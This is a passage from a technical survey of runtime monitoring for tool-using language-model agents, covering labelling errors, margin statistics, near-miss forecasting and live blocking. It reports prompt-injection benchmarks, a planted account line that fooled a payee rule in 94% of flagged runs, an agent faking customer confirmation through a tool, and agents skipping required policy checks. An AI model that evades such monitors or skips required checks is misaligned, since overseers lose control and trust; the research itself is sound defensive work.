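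Parsing errors also tend to repeat. Kekatos and colleagues sorted tools into types of risky action by looking for keywords in their names. Measured against hand labels for 54 tools, this method had 90% precision and 84% recall. An early version used the keyword "ack" to match "acknowledge" and treated any tool whose name contained it as an approval. "Slack" also contains "ack", so every call to `invite_user_to_slack` counted as an approval and silenced all later alarms in that run. Correcting this and a similar error raised the share of successful attacks detected in the Slack tasks from 40% to 64%.

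A database query avoids guessing from names, but it has to return the value as it was when the agent acted. Order B was 20 days old when the agent refunded it, which gives a margin of 10 days on R2. If an auditor runs the monitor 15 days later and the labelling function looks up the order's current age, it gets 35 days and the margin becomes −5 days.

Turning free text into propositions requires a classifier or a language model. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes TemporalGuard, a system that turns chat messages into propositions and checks them against rules about the past. A labelling function can also report its uncertainty, as in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024), where a noisy labelling function returns a probability for each proposition instead of a yes or no.

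### Language models as judges and as labellers

Alamdari and colleagues compared language models that judged the rules directly with language models that only labelled events for a monitor. The table describes their three simulated environments, and its last column shows how accurately six language models labelled individual propositions.

| Environment | Agent's task | One of the rules | Labelling accuracy |
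|---|---|---|---|
| IPC-Trucks | Deliver 20 packages | Deliver package 2 before package 1 | 77–79% |
| TextWorld | Cook a meal | Examine an item in the step after taking it | 87–99% |
| ScienceWorld | Measure with a thermometer | Go through a door in the step after opening it | 98–99% |

They generated logs with several agents and audited them in four ways:

- A judge read the log and the rules in English.
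- A judge also saw examples of obeying and breaking each rule.
- A judge saw the examples and a list of the propositions that were true at each step.
- A language model labelled the propositions, and a temporal monitor applied the rules.

Each method received an F1 score over 40 runs, which is high only if the method finds most violations and raises few false alarms. Labelling plus a monitor scored highest throughout, and even with small labelling models it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge. Giving judges the true propositions did not reliably raise their scores, which suggests that the judges had more trouble tracking the order of events than recognizing them.

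The design somewhat favors the monitor, because the correct answers came from the same monitor running on perfect labels. The labelling method could therefore lose points only through bad labels, while a mistake in translating an English rule into a formula would have counted against the judges.

A second experiment removed the labelling problem. Each step of an artificial log described an animal, a shape, a color and a number, and the models had to decide whether a complete log satisfied a rule. The simple rule was "eventually A, and later B", and the complex rule combined 16 such sequences in a branching tree. Half of the logs satisfied the rule, so guessing would be right half the time.

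On the simple rule, smaller models began to fail when A and B were about 10 steps apart, and their accuracy fell nearly to chance as the gap grew towards 1,000 steps. The strongest models stayed accurate on the simple rule but declined on the complex one. The same happened as the number of rules rose from 1 to 20. Describing more objects in each step also hurt the smaller models on the simple rule and the strongest models on the complex one. Wording the rules more precisely or adding the formula did not reliably help.

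These results come from models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had no tools. Current models are much stronger, and a judge that could run code might write its own monitor. Accuracy isn't the only reason to separate the two jobs, though, because anyone can check that a monitor's conclusions follow from its labels.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that no continuation of a run can overturn a verdict of "violated" or "satisfied" if the labelling function is perfect, meaning that it reports every relevant proposition and never a false one. The monitor may occasionally return "undecided" when the outcome is already certain. This soundness theorem does not cover labels that are 78% accurate. To limit the damage from a false label, they used a version of the monitor in their auditing experiments that restarts a rule after each final verdict, so one mistake doesn't mark the rest of the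 run as a violation.

### What the AgentDojo and STAC logs leave out

A labelling function can't recover an event that the log didn't record. Kekatos and colleagues had this problem when they replayed existing security benchmarks through MonPoly, a monitor for metric first-order temporal logic. The benchmarks were AgentDojo, whose attacks plant instructions in the emails or web pages an agent reads; STAC, whose attacks chain together tool calls that look harmless individually; and R-Judge, a set of agent records labelled safe or unsafe. The monitor flagged a run if any of five kinds of risky action occurred without an earlier approval.

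| Recorded runs | Flagged |
|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo, harmless GPT-4o runs | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC attack chains | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| R-Judge, unsafe records | 71 of 301 (23.6%) |
| R-Judge, safe records | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

Temporal logic contributes little to the seemingly decent detection rates on AgentDojo and STAC. AgentDojo's logs contain no approvals because each run has a single user message, so the user never gets a turn to approve anything. The rule "No risky action without approval" therefore flags every risky action, as a keyword filter would. In the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97% of successful attacks but also 79% of harmless runs.

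The problem comes from how these benchmarks work, not from agent logs in general. Kekatos and colleagues found that 52.5% of 1,980 conversations from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, contained clear permission before a change, compared with 0.6% of STAC chains.

Rules that used more of the log did better. In one pair of banking runs, the agent made the same three calls, ending in a transfer, but one transfer went to a supplier from the account's payment history and the other went to an account number that appeared only in a planted email. A rule that flagged only transfers to payees absent from earlier account data reduced alarms on harmless banking runs from 44% to 24%, but detection also fell from 79% to 70%.

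The first version of this rule was easy to bypass. One planted line, formatted like an account entry, made the monitor accept the attacker's account in 94% of the runs it had flagged. Kekatos and colleagues then required the payee to come from the result of a lookup that the agent had actually made. This stopped the attack in every case and left the detection and false alarm rates unchanged. An attacker who controls the queried tool could still bypass the rule. Both versions gave the same results on the original logs, so a test without this attack would not have revealed the weakness.

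They recommend recording twelve fields for each event: timestamp, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval ID, session ID, the state before, the state after, and how far the source can be trusted. None of the three benchmarks recorded real timestamps, so a rule like R3 would have no margin in minutes on any of them. R1 needs amounts, but the list has no separate field for them. A log for graded monitoring should add one or record enough of the state to calculate the amounts.

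### Violations that the agent cannot see

A complete log can still lack the fact that decides whether an action was allowed. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an assistant to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the three files contains pay guidance that only HR and management may see, but neither the file's name nor the tool results show this.

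Wu and Gong wrote 60 risky and 60 safe cases of this kind. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, broke the policy in 90% to 98% of the risky cases. The instructions told them to be proactive and avoid unnecessary questions, which probably raised the rate. Adding general policy rules to the prompt, but not the facts about particular files and people, reduced the overall violation rate across the five models from 95% to 41%.

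They then compared two checkers on the recorded runs. One searched the visible content for signs such as salary terms and dollar amounts, and it classified 68.8% of runs correctly but caught only 40% of violations. The other could consult the organization's records about people and files. It classified 93.0% of runs correctly, raised 5 false alarms, and missed 37 of the 304 violations.

The second checker had complete records, which few companies could provide. In a separate test, Wu and Gong deleted records at random. The checker caught every violation with all the records, an average of 87% with nine-tenths of them, and 52% with half. Deleting one frequently used external contact lowered detection by 23 percentage points.

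Something similar could happen in the refund run if order B had a fraud hold in a database that none of the agent's tools displayed. Even a proper lookup would not reveal the hold, and the margins on R1 to R3 would stay the same. When a monitor can't retrieve a required fact, such as whether a hold exists, it should return "unknown" instead of assuming there is no hold.

### Evaluators that disagree

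Measuring how often a labelling function or monitor is wrong requires trustworthy verdicts to compare it with. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) shows how hard these can be to get. In the study, four automatic methods scored 2,160 airline and retail conversations from τ²-bench, and two people labelled 120 of them. The table gives each method's estimated agreement with the final human labels on policy compliance.

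| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Call every conversation compliant | 68.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini judge reading the transcript | 67.2% |
| The same judge with the policy document | 67.1% |
| Comparison of the final database with the expected one | 65.3% |
| Check of whether a database change was expected and whether one occurred | 59.5% |

None of the methods beat the rule that calls everything compliant. The differences are small compared with the uncertainty, so the table doesn't establish a ranking. The human labels were also not very reliable. The two annotators agreed on 65% of conversations at first and on 74% after discussing the criteria, which was only modestly better than chance. They settled on judging whether the final state complied with the policy, so a latent failure could count as compliant. These labels would therefore be a poor test for a monitor of skipped checks.

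The methods differed more on forbidden database changes. The annotators confirmed 11 of them, and the GPT-4.1 mini judge passed all 11, with or without the policy. A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 6 without the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of 55 entirely correct conversations. The simple check of database changes caught all 11 without calling a model, but it requires specifying in advance whether each task calls for a change, and it can't detect when an expected change has the wrong content.

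A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. When the GPT-4.1 mini judge scored the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but its verdicts matched the database comparison on only 56.2% of conversations.

Some errors came from shortening the log. Im also tested a model that checked proposed database changes but received only the first 800 characters of each message. In one run, an order's status began at character 950 of a tool result, and the model rejected a valid change five times, mostly because it couldn't confirm the status. A labelling function should therefore record whether a fact was absent from the log or outside the part it read.

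Im suggests turning each policy clause into a condition that a program can check against individual events, and flagging the clauses that need interpretation. Temporal monitors are well suited to the checkable clauses, but their verdicts still depend on the labels for each event.

### How label errors change the margin

The refund run has a $30 margin on R1. Suppose the labelling function reads refund amounts from chat messages and may have misread one of them by up to $40. The true margin could be anywhere from −$10 to $70, so the run may or may not have violated R1. If the function could have misread both refunds by that much, the range would be −$50 to $110.

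A monitor can calculate such ranges for a whole formula by running the margin arithmetic twice, once with the lowest possible margin of each predicate and once with the highest. "Not" swaps the two ends. As with an unfinished run, the verdict is settled only if the whole range lies on one side of zero. But the range doesn't account for missed events. If the labelling function missed the $290 refund, the total would appear to be $180 and the margin $320.

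Missed events matter even more for rules such as R4. Suppose an agent correctly looks up 20 orders before refunding them, and the labelling function independently misses 2% of lookups. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33.

If the labelling function independently misses 2% of lookups, a run with 20 lookups has a 33% chance of a false alarm, and a run with 100 has an 87% chance. To keep the chance below 5% in a run with 20 lookups, the function could miss only about one lookup in 400. If 1% of runs really contained a skipped lookup, then at the 2% miss rate, 1,000 runs with 20 lookups each would produce about 10 genuine alarms and 330 false ones.

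Real errors are often correlated. If a parser misses every lookup made with a renamed tool, it causes 20 false alarms in some runs and none in others. The 33% calculation doesn't apply to such errors, but they are easier to find and fix than scattered ones.

A false approval instead hides violations, as the "ack" error did. "Once" stays true after a single positive label, so one mistaken label can make every later action that depends on the approval look authorized. The same problem arises with reward machines, automata that track progress through a task and set an agent's rewards. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) warns that label errors can make a reward machine's estimated state diverge rapidly from its true state. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) explains that each estimate builds on the last, so one wrong state affects all later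 predictions.

One remedy is to keep the classifier's probabilities instead of converting them to yes-or-no labels. Suppose a classifier estimates that two messages before a refund have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5 of being the customer's confirmation. If the errors are independent, the probability that neither message was a confirmation is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. A monitor that accepted any label with a probability above 0.6 would record a confirmation after the first message and lose this uncertainty.

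*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) samples definite traces from a noisy one. A graded monitor could similarly sample perhaps 1,000 plausible versions of a log, compute the margin of each, and report how many margins are negative. The accuracy of the result would depend on the probabilities used for sampling and on whether any assumption that the errors are independent holds.

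Noise also biases the margin. Suppose an agent refunds 20 orders that are each exactly 20 days old, so the true margin on R2 is 10 days. The labelling function reads the ages from text, with independent errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 3 days. Each order's measured margin is right on average, but the "always" operator takes the smallest, which usually belongs to an order whose age was overestimated. If the errors are normally distributed, the smallest of 20 measured margins is on average 1.87 standard deviations too low, so the overall margin averages about 4.4 days. With 100 such orders, it averages about 2.5 days.

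This bias doesn't depend on the normal distribution. The smallest reading can't exceed the reading for the order that is truly closest to the limit, and that reading is correct on average. The average minimum therefore can't be above the true margin and is usually below it. Long runs tend to look closer to violation than short ones, even if the agent behaves identically. "Eventually" rules have the opposite bias because they take a maximum.

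Asking the same model to read the text again may not help much, since Im's judge repeated nearly all of its verdicts, whether right or wrong. A better check is to use the database to look up the orders with the smallest margins before counting the run as a near-miss. This corrects ages that the labelling function overestimated, but it can miss an old order that looked recent, so the check should also include a random sample of the other orders.

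## Measuring near-misses across many trajectories

Checking the smallest margins shows whether a single run really came close to breaking a rule. A company choosing between two refund agents needs to know which one comes close more often, which requires a statistic over many runs.

In *ROVER*, Sakano, An and colleagues (2025) collected 100 runs of a simulated racing game and calculated the sum of the margins for each rule, the worst margin, and the average margin of the runs that broke the rule. They did the same for a mobile robot and used the results to retrain both systems. The sum improved on all six rules, but the worst margin and the average margin of the rule-breaking runs improved on only three, so a system can do better overall without its violations becoming milder. None of these numbers measures how many runs barely kept a rule.

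### Four statistics and their denominators

The four statistics below would fill that gap for agents. The first two suit rules with numerical margins, such as R1 to R3, and the last two suit required checks and guardrails.

| Statistic | What to count | What to divide by |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow-margin share | Runs that kept the rule with a margin below a chosen threshold | Runs that triggered the rule and kept it |
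| Low quantile | The margin that, say, 5% of runs fall below | Runs that triggered the rule |
| Skipped-check rate | Runs with a latent failure | Runs with an action that required a check |
| Blocked-attempt rate | Occasions when a guardrail refused a forbidden request | Occasions when the agent could have made one |

Comparing agents by near-misses per conversation can give the opposite ranking from comparing them by near-misses per opportunity. Suppose a guardrail blocks agent A from issuing a forbidden refund in 40 of 1,000 conversations and agent B in 60 of 1,000, so B looks worse. If customers asked A for a forbidden refund in only 50 conversations and asked B in 300, then A tried to issue one in 80% of the conversations where it was asked, and B in 20%. A refused request and its repeats should count as one opportunity.

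A different problem with the narrow-margin share is that it can fall when the agent gets worse. Suppose 80 of 100 runs keep R1 comfortably, 15 keep it narrowly and 5 break it. The share is 15 of the 95 runs that keep R1, or 16%. If a new version turns ten of the narrow runs into violations, the share falls to 5 out of 85, or 6%, even though violations have risen from 5 to 15. The violation rate therefore has to appear next to the share.

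A low quantile over all triggered runs avoids this problem, since violations stay in the data as negative margins. It also needs no threshold, but it is noisy. With 200 independent runs, the estimated 5th percentile is the 10th smallest margin, and a 95% interval runs from about the 4th smallest to the 17th. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) plots a curve of such quantiles for language-model agents, which avoids having to choose a single level such as 5%. However, its curves show risk costs that a scorer assigned to each step, not distances from a rule.

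Each rule needs its own statistics, as in Sakano and colleagues' study. The runs should also be of similar length, because noise makes long runs look closer to violating a rule.

### Skipped checks on an airline benchmark

Rabinovich and colleagues measured the skipped-check rate on six tool-using agents. They used ToolGuard, a framework that turns a written policy into guard code for each tool that changes the system's state. A guard normally runs before a tool call and looks up the facts required to check the call against the policy. Rabinovich and colleagues instead ran the guards on recorded conversations and searched the earlier tool results for each required fact. They counted a run as a near-miss if a fact was missing from those results but the final database was correct.

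The researchers tried two ways of recognizing equivalent lookups. In one, a language model read the history and reconstructed what the missing lookup would have returned, ignoring anything the customer had said. In the other, a language model wrote search code for each lookup tool, and that code ran on the conversations.

One of the researchers annotated about 400 runs by Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2.5 and found near-misses in 7% of each agent's runs. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched the annotations completely. Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex also found every near-miss, but it failed to detect many of the agents' lookups, so it reported rates of 17% and 20%, more than twice the annotated rate.

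The detector's perfect result comes from only about 28 near-misses, so it is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 88%. Rabinovich and colleagues also chose this detector because it did best on these runs, and the annotations covered only two of the six agents.

In the main experiment, each agent attempted each of 50 airline tasks four times, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. The tasks came from τ²-verified, a corrected version of τ²-bench. The counts in the table are calculated from the published rates, and the last column gives a 95% confidence interval for the near-miss rate.

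| Agent | Policy violations | Near-misses, all runs | Near-misses, runs with a state-changing call | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 chat | 12.0% | 8.5% | 17 of 98 (17.3%) | 11–26% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.5% | 7.0% | 14 of 97 (14.4%) | 9–23% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5% | 6.0% | 12 of 85 (14.0%) | 8–23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.0% | 7.0% | 14 of 116 (12.1%) | 7–19% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 18.2% | 4.0% | 8 of 93 (8.6%) | 4–16% |
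| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.7% | 6.1% | about 12 of 144 (8.4%) | 5–14% |

The policy lets agents move passengers only to flights marked "available", but confirming that status was the check agents skipped most often. The researchers had added the tool for this check, one of two that the benchmark lacked. The agents had the tool and didn't use it, so these were real omissions, but the rates might have been different with only the benchmark's original tools. Agents also tended to reuse the payment method from the original reservation without checking that it was still in the customer's account.

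Claude Sonnet 4 had more near-misses than Gemini 3 Pro as a share of all runs, but fewer as a share of runs with a state-changing call. The second denominator is better, since an agent that changes nothing can't skip a check before a change. But it favors agents that make needless changes. Qwen often used state-changing tools when the task didn't require it, so Rabinovich and colleagues treat its low rate with caution.

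Failed runs also distort the rates, because only a run with the correct final database can count as a near-miss. Qwen failed 61% of its runs, leaving about 78 successes. Its 12 near-misses give it the lowest rate of the six agents when all runs are counted, but they are about 15% of its successful runs, the second-highest share. The most suitable denominator would be successful runs that contain a state-changing call.

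The study found no clear relation between near-misses and policy violations. GPT-5 chat had the fewest violations and the most near-misses, and the rank correlation across the six agents is about −0.54. With six agents, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. The definitions also make a positive correlation less likely, because a run in which the agent skips a check counts as a violation instead of a near-miss if the unchecked fact turns out to be bad.

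### The same test as a temporal rule

The study's yes-or-no test can be written in temporal logic. For every state-changing call *c* and every fact *q*,

G((change(*c*) ∧ needs(*c*, *q*)) → O obtained(*q*)).

Here needs(*c*, *q*) means that the policy on call *c* depends on fact *q*, and obtained(*q*) means that a tool result contained *q*. A near-miss is a run that breaks this rule but still ends with the correct database. The guard code supplies the needs labels and the history search supplies the obtained labels, so most of the work is labelling rather than temporal logic.

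A margin would add some detail, such as how many facts the agent missed or how out of date a reading was. For numeric facts, it would also show how favorable the unchecked value was. For example, order B was 10 days inside the age limit.

None of these numbers measures how lucky the agent was, because that depends on how often the skipped check would have found a problem. Suppose that 5% of the flights customers request are unavailable and that an agent skips the status check in 17% of its flight changes. If the two are independent, the agent will book an unavailable flight in about 0.17 × 0.05, or 0.9%, of its changes. This is the simplest way to estimate violations from near-misses, and it needs only a base rate from the company's records. Independence is doubtful, though, because an agent might check more carefully when a request looks unusual, or a customer with an ineligible order might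 discourage it from checking.

### How uncertain the rates are

The intervals in the table use Wilson's formula, which works better for small counts than adding and subtracting a standard error. For a rate *p* in *n* runs, the limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. GPT-5 chat's 17 near-misses in 98 runs give about 11% to 26%, and gpt-oss-120b's 8 in 93 give about 4% to 16%. If the two agents had the same true rate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. The table is therefore weak evidence for ranking the agents, though it does show that latent failures are fairly common.

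The real uncertainty is larger because the formula assumes independent runs. Each agent attempted every task four times, and an agent that skips a check on one attempt will probably skip it again on the next. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing *n* by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of attempts per task and ρ is the correlation between attempts. If ρ were 0.5 and every relevant task contributed four runs, GPT-5 chat's 98 runs would count as about 39 independent runs, and its interval would widen to about 9–32%.

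An analyst who has the data can estimate the uncertainty in the rate without guessing ρ, by repeatedly drawing 50 tasks at random with replacement, keeping all four attempts at each, and seeing how much the rate varies. More attempts at the same tasks would reduce the uncertainty only a little, because the main limit is the number of different tasks. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 10% rate from a 15% rate, a company would need nearly 700 independent runs per agent.

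### From near-crashes to crashes

Counting near-misses is useful for safety only if we can learn something about violations from them. Traffic engineers have studied the equivalent question for years, because crashes are too rare to use for quick comparisons of roads or cars. A common measure is time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if both kept their course and speed.

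*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) points out that counting events below a threshold does not by itself give the probability of a crash. Engineers therefore use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that fits a curve to the most extreme observations and extends it beyond the observed values. *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory* (Åsljung, 2017) gives the example of using ten years of sea levels to decide how high a barrier must be for the next hundred years.

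One version, called block maxima, keeps the most extreme value from each period or event. Another, called peaks over threshold, keeps every value beyond a cutoff. Applied to margins, the second method estimates the chance of a violation as

P(margin < 0) = ζ(1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here *u* is the cutoff, ζ is the share of runs with a margin below it, σ measures how widely those margins spread, and ξ sets the shape of the tail. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes ζe^(−u/σ). When ξ is negative, the tail ends at a finite point.

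Suppose 10% of runs end within $100 of the refund limit and σ is $40. The estimated chance of a violation is 0.8% with ξ = 0 and 1.3% with ξ = 0.2. With ξ = −0.4 it is zero, because the fitted tail ends exactly at the limit. A modest number of near-misses may not be enough to distinguish between these values of ξ.

*Safety analysis of passing maneuvers using extreme value theory* (Farah and Azevedo, 2017) tested both versions on data from 100 people in a driving simulator. The drivers overtook slower cars 1,287 times and had nine head-on collisions. The researchers left the collisions out when fitting the curves. The block maxima model used 463 passes that ended less than 1.5 seconds from a collision. It estimated a crash probability of 0.0179 for such passes, close to the observed 0.0191.

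The peaks-over-threshold model was less stable. Its estimate for all passes fell from 0.0063 with a cutoff of 0.25 seconds to 0.0005 with a cutoff of 1.5 seconds. The shortest cutoff came closest to the observed value of 0.0070, but the researchers could tell this only because they already knew how many crashes had occurred.

A second experiment tested the models on 100 different drivers and a different mix of speeds. The block maxima model predicted about 3 collisions, but 9 occurred. After adjusting for traffic conditions, its prediction was 3.4 and the other method's was 16.3. A model that fits one set of conditions well can therefore be wrong by a factor of three when conditions change.

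Predicting crashes from near-crashes has failed much more badly with data from real traffic. The 100-car study recorded about 250 drivers for a year with cameras and radar. *Selection bias in naturalistic driving studies* (Jonasson, Rootzén and Zholud) used that study's rear-end near-crashes to predict the number of rear-end crashes. Of 384 near-crashes, only 29 had radar data good enough to calculate the time to collision. The model predicted between 0.07 and 0.09 crashes, but 14 had happened.

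All but two of those crashes occurred in stop-and-go traffic, but the usable near-crashes occurred at higher speeds, so the model was fitted to a different kind of event. The narrow confidence interval did not reflect this difference, because it covers only random variation among events like those in the sample.

Other results are more favorable. In *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2017) estimated the frequency of rear-end collisions from 250,000 km of driving, and their results were reasonable compared with crash statistics. One way of fitting the curve made the drivers look much safer than average. The researchers attributed this to their being trained test drivers, which may be right but is hard to check. Åsljung also found in his thesis that distance from the point where a collision becomes unavoidable extrapolated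 better than distance from the collision itself.

Traffic researchers still disagree about how far to trust extreme value methods. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) cites studies in which these methods predicted crashes better than regression did, and it prefers peaks over threshold, which was the less stable method in the simulator. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) objects that the methods depend on strong, hard-to-verify assumptions about the tail, and that many events with a time to collision under 1.5 seconds end safely.

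### Forecasting rare behavior in language models

Language models make one part of this easier, because researchers can give a model the same input many times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability *p* that each query produces an unwanted behavior. It converts *p* to a score, −log(−log p), and assumes that the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as the score rises. It then fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it to forecast how risky the riskiest query in a much larger set will be.

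When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the truth. On multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, the forecast probabilities were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no query in the small set had reached a probability of 0.5, which is the harder and more useful case because the failure hasn't appeared yet. In all their tests, they drew the small and large sets from the same source.

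Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found larger problems with real prompts marked as toxic. They based the risk score on the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. They show that forecasts can fail when the tail is curved or when the small set lacks a rare kind of input. For example, a thousand refund conversations might include no order that arrived in two shipments. If the agent tends to refund such orders twice, even a careful curve fit to the other conversations won't reveal it.

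A single run can also miss a risk that repeated runs would reveal. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. The model complied with 1.6% of them when it gave its single most likely answer, but it complied with 74% at least once in 10,000 random samples. Rewording a request could change the probability by orders of magnitude. A near-miss rate for agents should therefore cover several attempts at each task and several wordings of it.

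*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimates the probability of a violation without extrapolating. It scores each response by subtracting its severity from a limit, which is also how the margin of "x ≤ c" is calculated. A program keeps the prompts with the smallest margins, generates variations that come at least as close to the limit, and repeats this until some responses cross it. The estimate is the product of the shares kept at each stage and the share of the last group that crosses the limit. If the program keeps the closest 10% twice and 30% of the last group cross the limit, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%.

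They tested excessively long responses on twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and repetitive responses on ten of them. Some estimates needed as few as 200 evaluations. But the prompts came from an artificial distribution, so the results can be used to compare models but don't show how often users would see the behavior. A company could try the same approach on simulated customers by following the R1 margin down to zero. The approach wouldn't work for R4, which has no intermediate margins.

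### When extrapolation is reasonable

The failures in traffic and language-model research suggest several checks to make before anyone turns near-misses into a violation rate.

| Condition | What happened without it | Check for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Near-misses and violations have similar causes | Jonasson and colleagues predicted under 0.1 crashes from high-speed near-crashes, and 14 occurred, mostly in stop-and-go traffic | Compare the tools, tasks and customers involved in each |
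| Future cases resemble the sample | Farah and Azevedo predicted 3 collisions at new speeds and observed 9 | Test the forecast on new kinds of tasks |
| The fitting choices matter little | Farah and Azevedo's estimates varied thirteenfold with the cutoff | Refit with several cutoffs and both methods |
| The sample includes the riskiest kinds of input | Schwarzer and Niekum found forecasts too low for all eleven models | Look for rare requests in older logs and add them |
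| The measure varies smoothly across the limit | Åsljung got worse extrapolations from distance to the collision itself | Plot the margins on both sides of zero |

R1 probably fails the last condition. An agent that can read the $500 limit can calculate how much it has left, so a total of $499 may reflect careful arithmetic instead of luck. Such totals would cluster just below the limit and make a violation look more likely than it is. R3 is a better candidate, because notification delays vary continuously and can run past the deadline. R4 has no margin while the agent obeys it, so extreme value theory can't be applied, and the base rate of bad facts is more useful.

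### A validation study for agents

Nobody appears to have tested whether margin statistics predict later violations by tool-using agents. A study could test this on 20 versions of a refund agent with different models and instructions. Each version would first complete 1,000 runs on one set of tasks. The researchers would calculate the four statistics from these runs, using thresholds fixed beforehand, and forecast each version's violation rate on a second set of tasks that includes new kinds of requests. They would then run each version on the second set and count the violations.

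The second set has to be large. If an agent breaks a rule in 1% of runs, 5,000 independent runs would produce about 50 violations, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 28% of its value. Testing more agent versions would also lower the rank correlation needed to pass the 5% significance test, from 0.89 with six versions to about 0.45 with 20.

The forecasts should be compared with a simple baseline, which assumes that each agent will keep breaking rules at the rate it did in the first set, because such baselines can be hard to beat. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a method that replays realistic conversations with an unreleased model to predict how often misbehavior will occur after release. When a behavior's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time. For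 smaller changes, it beat the previous model's rate as a forecast in only 3 of 9 categories. Near-miss statistics would be most valuable for agents with no violations in the first set, because the baseline can only predict zero for them.

The researchers could test latent failures more directly by rerunning each task in which an agent skipped a check, changing only the unchecked fact, for example by making order B 45 days old. Ten reruns would give a rough estimate of how often the refund would still go out. They should do the same for tasks in which the agent made the check, to see how much protection the check gives. An agent that skips a lookup but notices the order's age some other way would be less dangerous than its skipped-check rate implies.

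The study should report results separately for each rule, since late notifications might predict missed deadlines even if refund totals close to the limit don't predict overspending. Jonasson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about driving, where different kinds of crashes, vehicles and drivers bring different selection biases and need separate analyses.

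## Warning or blocking while the agent runs

A live monitor can calculate a margin before the agent's next call goes through, early enough to stop a particular refund, whereas statistics over many runs come too late. Using margins this way on tool-using language models is a proposal that nobody appears to have tested.

### From a margin to a response

When the refund agent requests a payment, the monitor can use the projected margin, which is the margin R1 would have if the payment went through. Suppose the company chooses these responses:

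- $100 or more: let the call through and log it.
- $50 to $99: let it through and remind the agent how much is left.
- $0 to $49: hold the call until a supervisor approves it.
- Below $0: block the call and tell the agent why.

| Minute | Request | Projected margin | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Refund A, $180 | $320 | Log |
| 20 | Refund B, $290 | $30 | Ask for approval |
| 30 | Refund C, $90 | −$60 | Block |

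The last row assumes that the supervisor approved the refund of B. If the supervisor refused it, the total would still be $180, and the refund of C would go through with a projected margin of $230.

R4 has no margin while the agent obeys it, so the monitor blocks the refund of B until the agent looks up the order. When several rules apply to one call, the monitor can use the strictest response. It would block the first request for B under R4. After the lookup, it would send the second request to the supervisor under R1.

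An agent breaks R3 by doing nothing, so there is no call to block. The monitor can instead remind the agent, send the notification itself, or prevent the agent from closing the conversation. For order A, a reminder sent with 20 minutes left would arrive at minute 45, seven minutes before the agent notified the customer anyway.

Approvals should come through a channel that the agent can't write to. Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, adds a tool that records a customer's confirmation in the trace. An agent could satisfy a confirmation rule by calling such a tool without asking the customer.

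### Setting the threshold

A good threshold gives few false alarms, misses few violations, and leaves enough time to respond. How these goals conflict depends on how the margin changes over time.

R3's margin shrinks steadily, so it crosses every positive threshold before a notification is late. If the log is correct, the monitor warns before every late notification, and the lead time equals the threshold. We need to measure only the number of false alarms. Suppose 10 notifications in 1,000 past runs were late and 99 arrived on time with less than 15 minutes to spare, including 20 with less than 5 minutes.

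| Alarm when this much time is left | Alarms | Genuine | Share genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 109 | 10 | 9% |
| 5 minutes | 30 | 10 | 33% |

The 5-minute alarm is more accurate, but it comes too late if a supervisor needs 10 minutes to respond. The company could automatically remind the agent at 15 minutes, since an unnecessary reminder does almost no harm, and call the supervisor at 10.

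R1's margin changes in jumps, so if the agent has $320 left and refunds $400, the margin goes from $320 to −$80 without coming near $50. An alarm on the margin of completed refunds would warn in advance only if its threshold were above $320, but it would then go off in many ordinary runs. An alarm on the projected margin would catch the $400 refund, but only once the agent has requested it. An earlier warning requires reading the customer's messages to see what the agent may soon be asked to pay.

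Costs can settle which response an alarm justifies. If a share *p* of alarms is genuine, a response costs *c*, a violation costs *L*, and the response prevents a share *e* of violations, responding is worthwhile on average when

p × e × L > c.

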